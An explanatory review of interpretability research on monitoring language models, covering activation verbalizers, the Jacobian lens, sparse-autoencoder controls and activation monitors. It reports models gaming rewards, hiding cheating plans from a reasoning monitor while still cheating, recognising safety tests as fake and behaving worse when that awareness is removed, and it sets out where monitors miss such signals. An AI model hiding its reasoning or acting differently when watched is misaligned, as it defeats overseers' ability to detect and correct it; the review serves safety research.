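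But benchmark questions look more like tests than ordinary conversations do. A verbalizer given an activation with exam-like content might describe the situation as an evaluation even if the target model had not represented it as one. The researchers concede that a verbalizer could in principle add inferences that go beyond what an activation contains, though they think this is harder when it receives only one activation and not the whole text.

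In one of two further checks, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because the rewriting also removed the exam-like content that could mislead the verbalizer.

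In the other check, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations by adding or subtracting a direction that separates a prompt about being tested from a similar control prompt. Measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations. So the descriptions respond to information in the activations and not just to the wording of a question. The descriptions may still overstate how much of that information is there when nobody adds it.

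The method also misses some awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it found this awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. This is partly because the method only samples some tokens. If a suspicion shows up in 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 82% of the time. But even the tokens next to an openly stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. A lack of references to testing is therefore poor evidence that a model believed a test was real.

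### J-space and what lies outside it

Another Anthropic project asks which parts of an activation a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues look for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. It uses the matrix

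$$J=\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right]$$

where *h* is the activation at some layer and *h*_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The matrix describes how a small change in *h* would, on average, change the vector from which the model chooses its words. The researchers average over 1,000 prompts, which leaves a general tendency to say a word rather than an effect that depends on one context. Multiplying *J* by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary.

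J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding a few of these word directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. SpLiCE describes CLIP's image vectors similarly, but its word vectors come from a separate text encoder, while J-space's word directions come from what the model itself is disposed to output. The part of an activation that lies in J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

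That small part strongly influences some kinds of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the spider without naming it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 such problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

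A follow-up experiment shows that the effect comes mostly from J-space. For each of 90 problems, the researchers found the unspoken concept with a probe that did not involve the lens. They then split the probe's direction into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically held only 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the part outside did so 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through J-space.

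Other abilities don't depend on J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

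The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, so the name was accurate every time, but it predicted only some of the model's behaviour. Sometimes the lens doesn't show the relevant information at all. When the model broke lines of text at the right width, the lens showed no numbers, though it did show them when someone asked how long a line was. A monitor that read only J-space could therefore miss a harmful habit that is as routine for the model as breaking lines.

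Content outside J-space may still be familiar to people. The model kept writing Spanish after the exchange, so it must also encode the language outside J-space, and "Spanish" is an ordinary human concept. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that models use distinctions people lack, and they see J-space as a concrete way to study how much of a model can be accessed directly through words. But the 10% figure is a share of variance, not of concepts, and it depends partly on the lens. The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that gives less weight to noisy activations and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

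The lens can also be used to check the natural language autoencoders. It is a fixed matrix that stores no facts, so it can't repeat memorized ones as a verbalizer might. In a model that had learned to exploit reward-model biases, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". During safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared in the tests. That change in behaviour is better evidence than a description alone that awareness of a test affects what a model does.

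### Labels that an untrained network can earn

A method of reading networks can be checked by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) ran this control on language models with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, then had a language model name the features and test the names on new text. In many cases the names scored about as well as those for trained models.

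A network with random weights still receives real words, and the word "dog" produces related activations each time it appears. A sparse autoencoder can isolate that pattern, and "dog" would be a correct name for it. But the feature can't explain how the network predicts text, because a random network can't predict text. An accurate name can therefore describe only the input. The same concern applies to a verbalizer that mostly summarizes what the target model read. Running the same procedure on a copy of the trained network with random weights would show how much of a score comes from the input.

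Earlier work had shown that a neuron's label can depend on the examples used to produce it, as with the BERT neuron whose apparent topic changed from one set of texts to another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a case where the usual kind of label leaves out what a neuron does. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John", so an overseer would learn little from it about why the model wrote that name.

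One way to test a label is to change a model's activations and check whether its text changes as the label predicts. A trained model can pass this test, but a random network can't because it can't write coherent text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. For each pair, language models wrote matched stories that differed only in which opposite they illustrated, and the direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories. Adding the directions to three models' activations changed their answers as intended. At the best settings, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2, on a scale that also required the answers to remain fluent and relevant.

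Testing labels by classification alone also has a weakness, because a probe can score well before researchers have enough data to tell which direction carries the concept. With eight stories on each side, the directions sorted new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93. But two directions for the same concept, made from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity rose to at least 0.91.

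### Written reasoning is a different object

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it without special tools. But that text is an output, so training can change it without changing the computation behind it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. On programming tasks, they penalised a model whenever another model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep plans to cheat out of its reasoning but often still cheated. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining much faster than it was.

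### Monitors that read activations

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

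Lindsey argues that the decline makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but it tries to confirm the results by other methods before fully trusting them. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

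One limit is the amount of output required. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at 500 tokens each would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. Overseers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and a random choice can easily miss a brief suspicion or plan.

False alarms are another limit. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage, and a monitor flags 90% of those transcripts and 4% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 90 with sabotage and 3,996 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged transcripts would contain sabotage, so a flag alone would not be proof. The monitor could still help investigators by reducing the number of transcripts they have to check from 100,000 to about 4,100.

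How much harm a wrong description does depends on how people use it. When researchers suspected that mistranslated training data caused the Russian answers, a wrong guess would only have led to a fruitless search. If they had released a model because the descriptions of its activations didn't mention being tested, they would have relied on a method that can miss a suspicion of being tested even when the model has just written it down. The measured benefits all come from using descriptions as leads and confirming them with other evidence.

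Fluent English may make that discipline harder to keep, because a sentence about a constructed scenario seems to need no interpretation, unlike a list of feature numbers. People who named vision features were often confident and wrong even though they had only pictures to go on. The auditing experiment can't show whether people would trust the descriptions too much, because its auditor was an AI. Researchers could test this by giving human auditors some descriptions of the wrong activations, without telling them which, and counting how often they still reported a convincing cause.
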